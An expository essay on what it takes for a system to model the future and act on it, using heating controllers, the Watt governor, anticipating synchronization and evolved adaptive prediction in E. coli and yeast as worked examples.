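# Minimal criteria for when a system models the future and acts on it

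## Reacting, predicting and planning

A system anticipates an event when it changes beforehand in a way that suits the event. Animals fatten before winter, and drivers brake before a bend. Biologists, control engineers, psychologists and neural network researchers all study anticipation, but they disagree about how much machinery it takes. Some cases seem to need very little. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) reported in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* turns down genes for using oxygen when it warms from 25 to 37°C, even when oxygen is plentiful. In nature, such warming often means that an animal has swallowed the bacterium, and the gut contains little oxygen. The change therefore suits the low oxygen that follows, but this leaves open whether the bacterium models its future or reacts to warmth.

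Whether a system models the future and acts on it depends on what counts as a model of the future and what evidence would show that the system has one. Several of these terms have loose everyday meanings, so this section starts with definitions.

### The basic terms

A reactive controller chooses its current output by applying a fixed rule to present and past inputs, without computing any future state. A hall light with a motion sensor works this way. It is still reactive if it has a timer that keeps it on for two minutes after the last movement, because it doesn't predict where the person will be next.

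Much reactive control is feedback. Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, use the word for two systems connected so that each influences the other. One of their examples is the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and closes the throttle, which slows the engine. This kind of correction can begin only after an error occurs. Control Global's *Using Feedforward Control To Deal With Disturbances* gives the example of a man who puts on a jacket on a chilly morning and takes it off once he has started to sweat.

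Feedforward instead responds to the cause of the error. If the man takes the jacket off when the sun comes out, he never sweats. Feedback that responds to how fast an error is growing can look similar, but Control Global points out that even this feedback cannot start until the disturbance has begun to show in the thing being controlled.

Feedforward can be as reactive as feedback. Haimerl, Rodrigues and Paton (2025), in *Time, control, and the nervous system*, describe how a cell repairs its membrane when calcium comes in through a tear, an arrangement they call "fundamentally reactive". Cells later evolved channels that open when the membrane is under tension, so the same calcium signal arrives before anything tears. Haimerl and colleagues regard this as an implicit prediction that tension leads to damage, which evolution could encode in the genome because the relation is so stable. No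 part of the cell computes a future tear, but the response is still anticipation, since the word covers any way of producing the early change.

Lead time is the interval between a response and the later event it is suited to. Someone who gets up at 6.30 for a 7.15 train has a lead time of forty-five minutes. Tagkopoulos and colleagues give the example of a rise in temperature that signals a fall in oxygen about 20 minutes later. A cell that responded to the warmth immediately would have a lead time of about 20 minutes. A long lead time proves little about the mechanism behind a response, since an alarm set a year ahead has a lead time of a year but contains no forecast.

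An internal model is a part of a system whose states and changes correspond to those of something else, so that it can stand in for that thing. A wristwatch is a crude internal model because its hands track the sun's position, and a person in a windowless office can use them to tell how close it is to dusk. Tagkopoulos and colleagues use the term in this modest sense for the circadian rhythm, the daily cycle inside living cells.

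A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is dark." Boedecker and Diehl (2021) note in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can also give each action a probability. Any system that acts on its observations has a policy, so finding one does not show how the system works.

Planning is one way of arriving at a policy. In a university course on reinforcement learning (learning what to do from reward), Machado defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, and planning as any computation that uses such a model to produce or improve a policy. Rovatsos, in *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of route-finding. Before anyone starts driving, a program lists the towns next to the starting point, then the towns next to those,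 checking each time for the destination. Planning therefore needs more than the kind of internal model a wristwatch has, which tracks the sun but contains no information about what its wearer's actions would lead to.

### Three ways to heat a house

Take a house on a winter evening. The family wants at least 18°C from six o'clock until nine. At five it is 19°C indoors and 0°C outside, and it will stay at 0°C all evening. Each hour the house loses a twentieth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and an hour of heating adds 3°C:

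next indoor temperature = *T* + 0.05 × (*T*out − *T*) + 3*u*

Here *T* is the current indoor temperature, *T*out is the outdoor temperature, and *u* is 1 if the heater runs for that hour and 0 if it does not. An hour of heating costs 1 unit of money before six and 2 units after.

Three controllers could run the heater. The threshold controller has an outdoor sensor and heats for one hour when the outdoor temperature falls to 0°C, which happens at five on ordinary winter evenings. The timer heats for one hour at five every day. The simulator takes a weather forecast and the prices, works through the equation for each possible schedule, and picks the cheapest one that keeps the family warm.

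At five o'clock the simulator calculates that without heating the room would be at about 18.05°C at six and 17.1°C at seven, which is too cold. Heating from five would bring the room to 21.1°C at six, after which it would cool to just over 18°C by nine, at a cost of 1. Heating from six would also work, but would cost 2, and starting at seven would be too late. The simulator therefore heats at five, as do the other two controllers. All three start about an hour before the room would otherwise drop below 18°C, a few minutes after six.

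An observer could watch a month of such evenings and still not know which controller was in the house. Either of two changes would reveal which one it was. The evening could be mild, with 15°C outside, so that the unheated room would still be at 18.3°C at nine and need no heating. Or the electricity company could move the cheap hour, so that heating costs 1 between six and seven and 2 at any other time.

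| Evening | Threshold controller | Timer | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 0°C outside, cheap before six | Heats at five | Heats at five | Heats at five |
| Mild: 15°C outside | Stays off | Heats at five | Stays off |
| 0°C outside, cheap from six to seven | Heats at five | Heats at five | Heats at six |

The mild evening distinguishes the timer from the threshold controller and the simulator, but the change in price is needed to tell those two apart.

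Engineers do build the simulator, in a method called model predictive control. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) describes a version that starts from the building's current state and a weather forecast. It searches for the sequence of heating inputs that minimises energy cost plus a penalty for predicted temperatures outside the comfort range. It then applies only the first input, measures the building again and repeats the search, so that errors in the model or the forecast have less time to build up. In one simulated building, at one setting of the allowed discomfort, this method used 31.9% less energy than the built-in controller and also reduced discomfort. Shi and Jones then ran it in an occupied home for three six-day periods, and discomfort stayed close to or below the limits they had set.

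But savings like these are a poor guide to how a controller works. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Relative to a constant setting, model predictive control saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%), and reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%). These intervals overlap too much to identify the controller from its savings. Both controllers used a learned model of the house, so the comparison doesn't show how well a purely reactive rule would have done.

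### Information, forecast and cause

Asking whether a system "predicts" can mean asking at least three things.

One question is whether the system carries information about the future, which it does if its present state changes the odds of a later event. Suppose an unheated room would be too cold at seven on three winter evenings in ten, but on nine in ten of the evenings when the outdoor sensor reads 0°C at five. Then the sensor's reading carries information about the room's temperature at seven. So do the timer's clock and a barometer that nobody reads. Tagkopoulos and colleagues make the general point with two events that each look random when watched separately, although one reliably follows the other after a fairly regular delay. Such information is easy to come by, because anything that tracks a cause also carries information about its effects.

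Whether the system computes a forecast is a separate question. At five o'clock the simulator calculates that the room will be 17.1°C at seven if left unheated. The timer and the threshold controller make no such calculation. Their installer made the forecast, using knowledge of winter evenings to choose the settings. Rovatsos separates prediction by the designer, when building a system, from prediction by the system while it runs. People can easily credit a machine with its designer's foresight. The bacterium had no designer to predict for it. Natural selection could have favoured its early response simply because cells that had it left more descendants.

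A system can forecast the future without acting on the forecast. Suppose a heating unit displays an excellent forecast of the room temperature, but a timer runs the heater. Deleting the forecast would not change the heating. We can test whether a forecast causes a system's behaviour by changing the forecast and watching what the system does. If an engineer feeds a false report of 0°C on a mild evening to a heater that is controlled by its forecast, the heater turns on and the family pays for warmth it did not need. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) sets separate criteria for prediction and its effects in artificial agents. Internal activity must anticipate later events, and disturbing the supposed mechanism must alter behaviour or the predictive activity itself.

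The false report also shows that acting on a forecast doesn't require the future to affect the past. The simulator heated because of a number in its memory at five o'clock, and the cold evening it was preparing for never came. *Predictive Dynamical Systems* describes this mathematically, with a system's next change depending on an estimate, available now, of its own later state. Whatever prepares a bacterium or a person for an event is also there beforehand, and it came from the senses, from learning or from evolution. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) recounts that the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who defined anticipatory systems by their internal predictive models, held that classical mechanics and the theory of computation cannot adequately describe them. But the simulator is an ordinary program, so acting on a forecast cannot by itself make a system impossible for those theories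 to describe.

### Evidence from outside and inside

Behavioural evidence is about the system's inputs and outputs, while mechanistic evidence is about what happens between them. The mild evening and the change in price are behavioural tests.

An investigator can learn quite a lot from behaviour alone. *Behavior, Organization, Substance* (2014) describes how the early cyberneticians Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified systems by the changes the systems produce in their surroundings. Their scheme included prediction by separating ordinary feedback from feedback that depends on the expected future position of a target. For example, a dog that runs straight at a flying ball behaves visibly differently from one that runs to where the ball will land.

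But suppose an engineer runs the simulator in advance for every combination of indoor temperature, forecast and price that is likely to occur in the house, records the answers in a table, and installs only the table. This controller would behave exactly like the simulator in the house, so it would pass both tests above and make the same mistake when given the false weather report. It has the simulator's policy, but it never calculates how warm the room will be at seven, so its control is reactive by the definition given earlier.

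A situation missing from the table, such as a third price band, might reveal that a system is using the table. Otherwise one has to look inside the system. The simulator, unlike the table, contains predicted temperatures for the unheated evening, and if someone raises them all above 18°C, the heater should stay off. If the family insulates the loft, the engineer can correct one number in the simulator, the rate of heat loss, and all its plans will reflect the change, whereas the engineer would have to check the table entry by entry. Reading a forecast off a system's internal activity does not show that the system uses it, and the heating unit with the screen is an example. Finding the forecast may also take most of the effort, because nobody has labelled the parts of a brain or a trained network.

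*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats "model" as a continuum, from explicit models of states and of how actions change them to policies in which facts about the environment are only implicit. Even a stimulus–response system can contain such facts "in disguise". On this view the threshold controller has a model too, since its 0°C setting reflects how winter evenings affect this house. That seems partly right, because one could learn something about the local climate from the setting. But the criterion is too loose. Almost anything that works well in its surroundings would meet it, including the hall light, and it is hard to see what experiment could show that a system has no model.

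Criteria can also be too strict. A criterion that required forecasts to come true would exclude the simulator whenever the weather service made a mistake, and would exclude a person who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry. A criterion that required the model to consist of written equations would exclude any system that stores the same relations across thousands of connections, where they are harder to read but may serve the same function. A useful criterion would exclude the timer and the table but include the simulator even when its forecast is wrong.

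## How a system can act early without an internal model

### Responding to change

Feedback that responds to how fast an error is growing, as well as to its size, sets its output in proportion to

*e* + *T*d × *e*′

where *e* is the present error, *e*′ is its rate of change, and *T*d is a length of time that the engineer chooses. Caltech's *PID Control* notes that this amounts to acting on a predicted error, which one finds by extending the present slope of the error in a straight line for a time *T*d. Course slides from Lund University call *T*d the prediction horizon.

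Suppose that at five o'clock the room in the earlier example is at 19°C and has been cooling by 1°C an hour. With *T*d set to an hour and a half, the controller acts as if the room were already at 17.5°C. Because that is below the family's 18°C, the controller turns on the heater about an hour before the room would get too cold. It needs no weather forecast, clock or equation for the house. It would also turn on the heater if the room had cooled only because of an open door that someone had just shut.

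*On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) describes a strategy that researchers have proposed for baseball fielders running to catch a high ball. Suppose the ball spends *T* seconds in the air and travels horizontally at speed *u*. Ignoring air resistance, its height after *t* seconds is ½*g* × *t*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). For someone standing at the landing point, height divided by distance is therefore *gt*/(2*u*), which rises at a constant rate. The rise speeds up if the fielder is too far forward and slows down if the fielder is too far back. A fielder who keeps moving so that the ratio rises at a constant rate will meet the ball without working out where it will land.

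Bacteria similarly use change over time to find food. *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a random new direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of an attractant, such as an amino acid, over roughly the last second with the concentration over the few seconds before. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so runs towards the source last longer than runs away from it. Attractant binding to the cell's receptors quickly suppresses the signal for tumbling, while a slower chemical change to the receptors restores it. The receptors' chemical state therefore lags behind the concentration and records the recent past.

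This behaviour, called chemotaxis, takes cells to places where they will later find more food. But when experimenters suddenly raise the attractant concentration everywhere, the cells also tumble less for a while, although no direction is better than any other. They are responding to the recent rise in concentration, regardless of what concentrations they will meet next.

### The Watt governor

The rate-based heater raises a problem of description. An engineer can call the 17.5°C in its formula the predicted temperature at half past six, while someone else can call it the present temperature minus one and a half times the measured rate of cooling. Philosophers have had a similar argument about the steam engine governor, with its spinning balls on swinging arms.

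In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something well without representations, meaning inner states that stand in for outer ones. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. In Watt's governor, the arms, the valve and the engine all affect one another continuously, without this sequence of steps.

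In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replies to van Gelder's reasons for denying that the governor's arm angle represents engine speed. Van Gelder observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not make one a representation of the other, and that even the correlation fails while the speed is changing, because the arms lag behind. His main reason was that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, a relationship he thought too complex for the idea of representation to capture. Bechtel replies that Watt added the arms because the flywheel's speed could not move the valve directly. The arms convert speed into an angle that the valve linkage can use, so Bechtel concludes that the angle stands in for the speed, even though the lag sometimes makes it slightly wrong.

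Bechtel's reply is convincing about the present speed, since it is hard to explain why the governor has arms without saying that they register speed. But no part of the governor stands in for a speed the engine has not yet reached, so the governor can contain a representation of the present speed and still be purely reactive.

One can still describe the governor as a predictor. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) used a model in which the arm angle returns to its equilibrium value at some rate, with random disturbances. They derived how a device would behave if it acted to reduce the difference between the model's prediction and the observed angle. With a very fast rate of return and suitable values for the other constants, they recovered the standard equation for the engine's speed near equilibrium. They conclude that the model is a tool for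 people describing the governor. Looking for it inside the device would be a category mistake, because no part of the machine corresponds to its random disturbances or rate of return.

If even a governor can be described as predicting, then being able to describe a brain or a bacterium that way is weak evidence that it predicts. The same goes for the rate-based heater. Its circuit can add the two terms without storing a future temperature, so it seems best to count it as reactive.

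### A follower that runs ahead

Extrapolating from a signal's slope works only while the slope persists. In 2000 the physicist Henning Voss described anticipating synchronization, in which one system runs ahead of another by a fixed interval. This can work even when the other system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state soon grow into large ones. The system that runs ahead, called the follower, receives a signal from the other, called the driver, and sends nothing back.

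In Voss's first scheme, the driver responds to its own past:

*x*′(*t*) = −*a* × *x*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t* − τ))

Here *x* is the driver's state and *x*′ its rate of change. The first term pulls *x* towards zero at a rate set by the positive constant *a*. The second is a push that depends, through some function *f*, on the driver's state a time τ earlier. The follower, *y*, obeys the same rule except that its push depends on the driver's state now:

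*y*′(*t*) = −*a* × *y*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t*))

To see how far ahead the follower gets, write the driver's equation for a time τ later:

*x*′(*t* + τ) = −*a* × *x*(*t* + τ) + *f*(*x*(*t*))

The last term is now the same as the follower's. Let Δ(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − *x*(*t* + τ) be the gap between the follower now and the driver a time τ from now. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels *f* and leaves

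Δ′(*t*) = −*a* × Δ(*t*), so that Δ(*t*) = Δ(0) × e^(−*at*)

The gap shrinks exponentially, and the follower settles into the state the driver will reach a time τ later. Calvo, Chialvo and colleagues point out in *Anticipated synchronization* that this holds for any function *f* and any delay.

Two tanks of water show why there is nothing mysterious about it. Each tank loses half of its warmth above room temperature every minute, which corresponds to *a* = 0.69 per minute. A heater adds 6°C during any minute in which its thermometer reading is below 8°C above room temperature. The first tank's heater receives that tank's own reading two minutes late. The second tank's heater receives the first tank's reading immediately. The first tank starts at room temperature, where it has been for some time, and the second starts at 17°C above it. Updating the temperatures once a minute gives these values,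 in degrees above room temperature:

| Minute | First tank (driver) | Second tank (follower) | First tank two minutes later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.25 | 11.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 6.63 | 5.63 | 1 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 3.31 | 2.81 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5.63 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 2.81 | 6.83 | 6.70 | 0.13 |

At minute 6 the second tank is already warming again while the first is still cooling. The first tank will start warming two minutes later, because the reading that will switch its heater on has not yet arrived. As Calvo and colleagues explain, the present state of the driver (here, the first tank) affects its own behaviour only after the delay, but affects the follower (the second tank) at once. If someone tipped cold water into the first tank, the second would not respond in advance, because none of the earlier readings depended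 on the added water.

Stepp and Turvey describe a 2001 experiment with the same layout. Part of a laser's light returned to it after a delay and also reached a second laser almost immediately. The first laser's brightness varied chaotically, and the second laser's brightness varied in the same way, but earlier.

### Putting the delay in the follower

The first scheme needs a driver with delayed feedback, and the lead time is whatever that delay happens to be. Voss's second scheme drops this requirement by putting the delay in the follower:

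*x*′(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*))

*y*′(*t*) = *f*(*y*(*t*)) + *K* × [*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)]

The term in brackets is the difference between the driver's present state and the follower's state a time τ ago, and *K* sets how strongly the follower corrects it. Once the difference is zero, the driver is where the follower was a time τ ago, so the follower is ahead by τ.

Because every correction responds to an old error, the lead is limited. Calvo and colleagues worked out the limit for two particles moving in a line at the same constant speed. The follower settles ahead of the driver only if *K*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With *K* equal to 1 per second, the lead must be shorter than 1.57 seconds. Halving *K* doubles the possible lead but weakens the corrections. Beyond the limit, the follower overcorrects and never settles. If *K* is 1 per second, the delay is one second and the driver moves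 at 10 metres per second, a follower set to the same speed settles 10 metres in front. A follower set to 12 metres per second settles 12 metres in front, which is 2 metres too far.

The limit is tighter for chaotic systems. Calvo and colleagues also studied a simple chaotic system that moves in steps and multiplies small errors by a factor α at each step. The follower can lead by fewer than 1/(α − 1) steps, which is fewer than ten if errors grow by 10% per step and at most one if they grow by 50%. In the 10% case, they made a follower fire pulses six steps before the driver, although the driver's pulses were irregularly timed. This worked only when the coupling strength was between 0.1 and about 0.19.

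*Dynamic Long-Term Anticipation of Chaotic States* (2001) increased the lead to several times the coupling delay by adding more variables to the follower. *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay* (2026) extends the theory to delays spread over a range of times.

In both schemes the follower shares the driver's rule of behaviour, but it turns out that a follower can do without it. Voss (2015), in *Signal prediction by anticipatory relaxation dynamics*, replaced *f*(*y*) with a simple pull towards zero:

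*y*′(*t*) = −*a* × *y*(*t*) + *K* × [*x*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − τ)]

Voss fed this follower a smooth random signal, so there was no driver's rule to copy. With a coupling delay (τ) of 2 seconds, the follower ran 0.91 seconds ahead of the signal and anticipated 91% of its peaks and troughs. After allowing for the lead, the correlation between the two was 0.99. For slow signals, Voss's formula for the lead reduces to (*K*τ − 1)/(*K* + *a*). With his settings of *K* = 5.4 and *a* = 5.3 per second, this gives 0.92 seconds, almost exactly the lead he found.

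Like the rate-based heater, this method in effect relies on the signal being too smooth to change direction abruptly. The follower reproduces slow changes early, but it can reproduce faster ones late. When Voss used a recording of a person's pulse, the follower led the main peaks by about 30 milliseconds but lagged behind the smaller dips. He expects this method to predict less far ahead than methods that use a model of the signal.

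### Strong and weak anticipation

Daniel Dubois, who studied the mathematics of anticipatory systems, distinguished two ways for a system's present state to depend on its possible future states. In weak anticipation, those future states come from a model. In strong anticipation, they come from the system itself. One of his examples is an equation for population growth in which next year's population appears on both sides:

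next = *r* × now × (1 − next)

Next year's population can be calculated from the present one, even though the equation next = *r* × now × (1 − next) makes the future seem to help determine itself. The equation rearranges to next = *r* × now / (1 + *r* × now), which uses only the present. If *r* is 3 and the population is now 0.5, both forms give 0.6 for next year.

Stepp and Turvey adopted Dubois's distinction and offered anticipating synchronization as a worked-out form of strong anticipation. On their account, the lead is a property of the driver and follower together and disappears if they are separated. Each part reacts only to present and past states. They were arguing against the view, held by Robert Rosen among others, that anticipation requires a predictive model. They took three examples favoured by supporters of that view and tried to explain each without such a model.

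Circadian rhythms are an obvious example because they run ahead of the day and can continue in constant light or darkness. Stepp and Turvey simulated chaotic followers using Voss's second scheme and reproduced several features of these rhythms. Followers with different delays led the same driver by different amounts, much as body temperature and the hormone cortisol start to rise at different times before waking. A follower switched to a new driver adjusted gradually, as body rhythms do after a shift in the day-night cycle. Several followers cut off from their driver slowly drifted out of sync with one another, much as heart rate, activity and body temperature do in chickens kept in constant red light.

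As an example of conditioning, Stepp and Turvey considered an animal that learns to shiver at a signal that precedes cold, before its body temperature falls. They rearranged an existing mathematical model of such learning and found a term that compares the disturbance with the animal's response on the previous trial. This resembles Voss's comparison of the driver's current state with the follower's earlier state.

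Their third example was fast movement, where signals from a limb reach the brain too late to guide the movement. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts those signals with a model of the limb. Stepp and Turvey suggest that the delay could produce the lead, as it does in Voss's follower, so the brain would not need detailed knowledge of the limb's mechanics. Voss mentions some indirect support from a study in which people tracked a chaotic signal by hand with delayed feedback. Their lead was shorter than the delay, as in his own system, and he thinks untrained people were unlikely to have a model of the signal.

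These examples show that such a mechanism is possible, but they are much weaker evidence that organisms use it. Stepp and Turvey compared the general pattern of their simulations with biological rhythms and did not fit the simulations to measurements from an animal. In the conditioning case, the animal's response on one trial depends on what it retained from earlier trials, and someone who favours internal models could call that memory a model of when the cold arrives.

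In *Whose Anticipations?*, Riegler argues more broadly that implicit anticipation underlies every other kind, strong or weak. Part of his evidence is Benjamin Libet's finding that brain activity preparing for a movement begins about 550 milliseconds before it, while people report deciding only about 200 milliseconds before it. But this is evidence about consciousness, and an unconscious process can still use a model, as the simulator that heats the house presumably does.

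### Is the follower a model?

The obvious reply to Stepp and Turvey is that the follower already contains a model. In both of Voss's original schemes, the follower's equation copies the driver's, including the function *f*. The second water tank has the same heat loss and heater as the first, and anyone can read the first tank's future temperature from it. By the definition used so far, the second tank is an internal model of the first.

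Stepp and Turvey answer that the copy need not be exact or even close. In one simulation, a simple oscillator with two variables ran ahead of a chaotic driver with three, though it made a large error when the driver changed course abruptly. They also found that anticipation was more reliable when the follower's settings matched the driver's. So a rough copy can be enough to anticipate the driver, but a closer copy does so more reliably, as one would expect if the copying contributed to the prediction.

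Cutting off the driver is a way to test this. If the second tank loses its signal and its heater stays off, it cools to room temperature while the first tank goes on warming and cooling. Voss's follower for smooth signals would also die away, because both followers need a continuous supply of information. A follower in the second scheme still has a complete rule of its own after the coupling is removed. In Stepp and Turvey's simulation, such a follower kept running ahead of the driver for a while and then drifted away, which they describe as relaxing back to its own natural behaviour. They found that it stayed ahead for longer when it matched the driver more closely. This seems to support the view that the follower has an internal model, since its predictions without the driver lasted only as long as its rule was a good enough copy of the driver's.

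Continuing without the driver is not enough, because a pendulum would keep swinging too. A stricter test would be to push the disconnected follower into an unusual state and compare its behavior with the driver's from the same state. The two would match, at least for a while, if the follower had copied the driver's rule, but not if it had only picked up the driver's usual rhythm.

Even a follower that passed this test would be forecasting, not planning. So the dispute over strong anticipation is partly about how broadly to define "model". Experiments can settle only what a system can do when disconnected or disturbed.

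Lead time is not enough to settle even that part. An early change that depends on whether the event is coming shows that the system had information about the event, but how early the change comes may depend entirely on the system's surroundings. If the first tank's reading took an hour to reach its own heater, the second tank would run an hour ahead instead of two minutes, even though nothing about the second tank had changed.

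## Evolved anticipation in bacteria and yeast

Many microbes live where one change regularly follows another. If the first change predicts the second reliably enough, natural selection can favour cells that respond to the first by preparing for the second. Biologists call this evolved response adaptive prediction. A well-known example is *E. coli* turning down its genes for using oxygen when its surroundings get warmer.

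Microbes are convenient for studying anticipatory responses because they reproduce quickly. In a few months, experimenters can grow hundreds of generations in conditions where a cue starts or stops predicting an event, and see whether the response changes.

### A simulated network that waits

Before testing living cells, Tagkopoulos and colleagues asked whether networks of ordinary chemical reactions could evolve to predict anything. They simulated populations of cells in which genes made RNA, RNA made proteins, and proteins could change form. Random mutations duplicated or deleted parts of these networks and altered which parts affected which. The protein that harvested food took a lot of energy to make, so cells did best if they made it only when food was available.

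In one of the nine simulated environments, food appeared shortly after either of two signals occurred alone, but not after both occurred together. This relation is a delayed "exclusive or". A cell that responded at once to each signal would make the protein too early, and would waste energy whenever both signals came. No stable solution appeared for about the first 1,100 epochs (an epoch was 4,500 units of simulated time). A rough solution then emerged, which responded to the first signal when the second was absent. A good solution arose only much later, after a gene had duplicated and the two copies had evolved separate roles.

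The fittest cell's network had 31 links. Tagkopoulos and colleagues removed links one at a time until removing any more would have lowered fitness by over 5%. This left 11 links, few enough to show how the delay worked. The first signal made the cell produce a protein that switched on the gene for the harvesting protein but blocked the last step in activating it. The cell therefore built up a stock of inactive harvesting protein while the signal lasted. When the signal ended, the blocking protein broke down quickly, and the stock became active at about the time the food arrived. The second signal worked in a similar way through another protein. When both signals came together, they converted these two proteins into inactive forms, so the cell made no harvesting protein.

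This is more than the threshold controller in the heating example does. During the wait, the inactive stock corresponds to food that is on its way, so the network seems to have an internal model by the modest definition. But like a wristwatch, it contains no information about what would happen if the cell acted differently. The simulation also shows only that such reactions can evolve to anticipate food, not that they have done so in any real cell.

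### Warmth and oxygen

If living *E. coli* treat warmth as a sign that oxygen will soon run low, warming should affect their gene activity in much the same way as losing oxygen does. Tagkopoulos and colleagues measured gene activity across the genome after each change and found a correlation of 0.39 between the two responses, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 no relation. The response to oxygen loss had a correlation of −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress, so a general reaction to any disturbance is unlikely to explain the result. The warmed cells also increased the activity of genes for an enzyme that works well when oxygen is scarce, although their medium contained 18% dissolved oxygen.

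The cell's chemistry might still force the two responses to occur together. To test this, Tagkopoulos and colleagues bred the bacteria in an environment that reversed the natural order. Oxygen rose from zero to 21% forty minutes after the temperature rose, and fell forty minutes after the temperature fell. The length of each period varied at random, so the cells could not use a regular rhythm as a cue. The old response was now harmful, because cells turned down their oxygen genes just before oxygen arrived.

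In fewer than a hundred generations, the bacteria's growth rate in warm, oxygen-rich conditions rose by more than 50%. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the responses to warming and to oxygen loss was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. At 44 minutes, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.06, respectively. The cell's chemistry clearly does not tie the two responses together very tightly.

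That does not show why the link evolved. Tagkopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some other, unknown feature of the bacterium's life in the wild could be responsible. The link also runs both ways. A loss of oxygen switched on genes that protect against heat, although a bacterium entering an animal meets the warmth first. The researchers suggest that *E. coli* also uses the two conditions together to confirm its present surroundings. If so, warmth may partly be evidence that the cell is already inside an animal, and the early response may depend as much on recognising that place as on predicting a change.

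### Lactose before maltose

If the earlier event triggered the response to the later one, but not the reverse, that would be better evidence of adaptation to their order. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for this one-way link in *E. coli*, which encounters lactose before maltose in the gut. Mitchell (2009), in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, the doctoral thesis behind that paper, estimates that the two sugars arrive about three hours apart. Using strains that glow when particular genes are active, he found that lactose switched on the maltose genes to a little over a third of their full response, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

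Links between sets of genes can be accidental, so Mitchell also tested whether this one was useful. He grew bacteria for three hours with or without lactose, then moved equal numbers of each to a medium with maltose as the only food. The bacteria that had been exposed to lactose grew into slightly larger populations (*p* = 0.02). Earlier exposure to maltose did not help bacteria grow on lactose, and earlier exposure to galactose or sucrose did not help them grow on maltose.

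The last test was whether the response would fade if maltose no longer followed lactose. Mitchell examined three lines of *E. coli* that had grown for 500 generations on plenty of lactose and no maltose. In all three, lactose had much less effect on the maltose genes than before, and growing on lactose first no longer helped the bacteria grow on maltose. They could still use maltose, and their maltose genes still responded to it. Only the early response had faded, as one would expect if it wasted energy when no maltose followed.

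Together, these three tests (a one-way link, a benefit in the natural order, and loss when the pairing ends) are much stronger evidence of anticipation than the early response alone. The third test is incomplete, however, because Mitchell compared the evolved lines only with their ancestor. Comparing them with lines that had spent the same 500 generations on lactose and then maltose would show whether the missing maltose caused the loss, or whether any bacteria adapting to so much lactose would have lost the response.

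### Stresses in wine

Mitchell and colleagues applied similar tests to the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, which people have used to make wine for thousands of years. As grape juice ferments, it heats up and ethanol accumulates. When the sugar runs out, the yeast switches to using oxygen, which produces reactive molecules that damage the cell (oxidative stress).

Mitchell gave yeast a mild dose of one stress, which about half the cells survived, and then a severe dose of another, which only one in 200 would normally survive. For every pair he tried, the first stress gave more protection when the two came in the order they occur in winemaking. After mild heat and then mild ethanol, survival of severe oxidative stress was 58 times the level expected from the stresses' separate effects. High salt, which is not part of this sequence, made almost no difference (1.06 times).

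A heated cell may switch on protective genes because it already needs them, which would explain part of this without anticipation. *Thoughts on the evolution of Core Environmental Responses in yeasts* points out that heat itself makes cells produce reactive oxygen molecules, but considers this explanation insufficient because heat does not switch on the same protection in another yeast, *Candida albicans*.

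Mitchell tested this more directly with 29 strains, each missing one of the genes that heat switches on ahead of oxidative stress. About 65% were unusually sensitive to oxidative stress, but none was unusually sensitive to heat. This suggests that heated yeast does not yet need these genes. But this test used 37°C for half an hour, whereas the protection experiments used 42°C for 45 minutes. Some of the genes might be useful immediately at the higher temperature.

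### When early preparation pays

Mitchell also worked out when selection should favour preparing early. Let *p* be the chance that the event follows the cue, *B* the benefit of being ready when it comes, and *C* the cost of getting ready. Compared with a cell that waits for the event itself, a cell that prepares gains *B* − *C* when the event follows and loses *C* when it does not. Its average gain for each cue is

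*p* × (*B* − *C*) − (1 − *p*) × *C* = *pB* − *C*

Early preparation is therefore beneficial when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*. Events that come without the cue don't affect this condition, because both cells respond to them in the same way.

Suppose that preparing for a change reduces a cell's growth by 1 unit, and being prepared when the change comes adds 5. Preparing then increases average growth if the change follows the cue more than 20% of the time. But a false alarm may reduce growth by more than 1 unit, because the cell may keep preparing for as long as the cue lasts. If a false alarm reduces growth by 3 units, the average gain is 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the change follows the cue, and *p* must be above about 43% for preparing to increase growth.

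| Chance that the event follows the cue | Average gain if a false alarm costs 1 | Average gain if a false alarm costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 3.3 |

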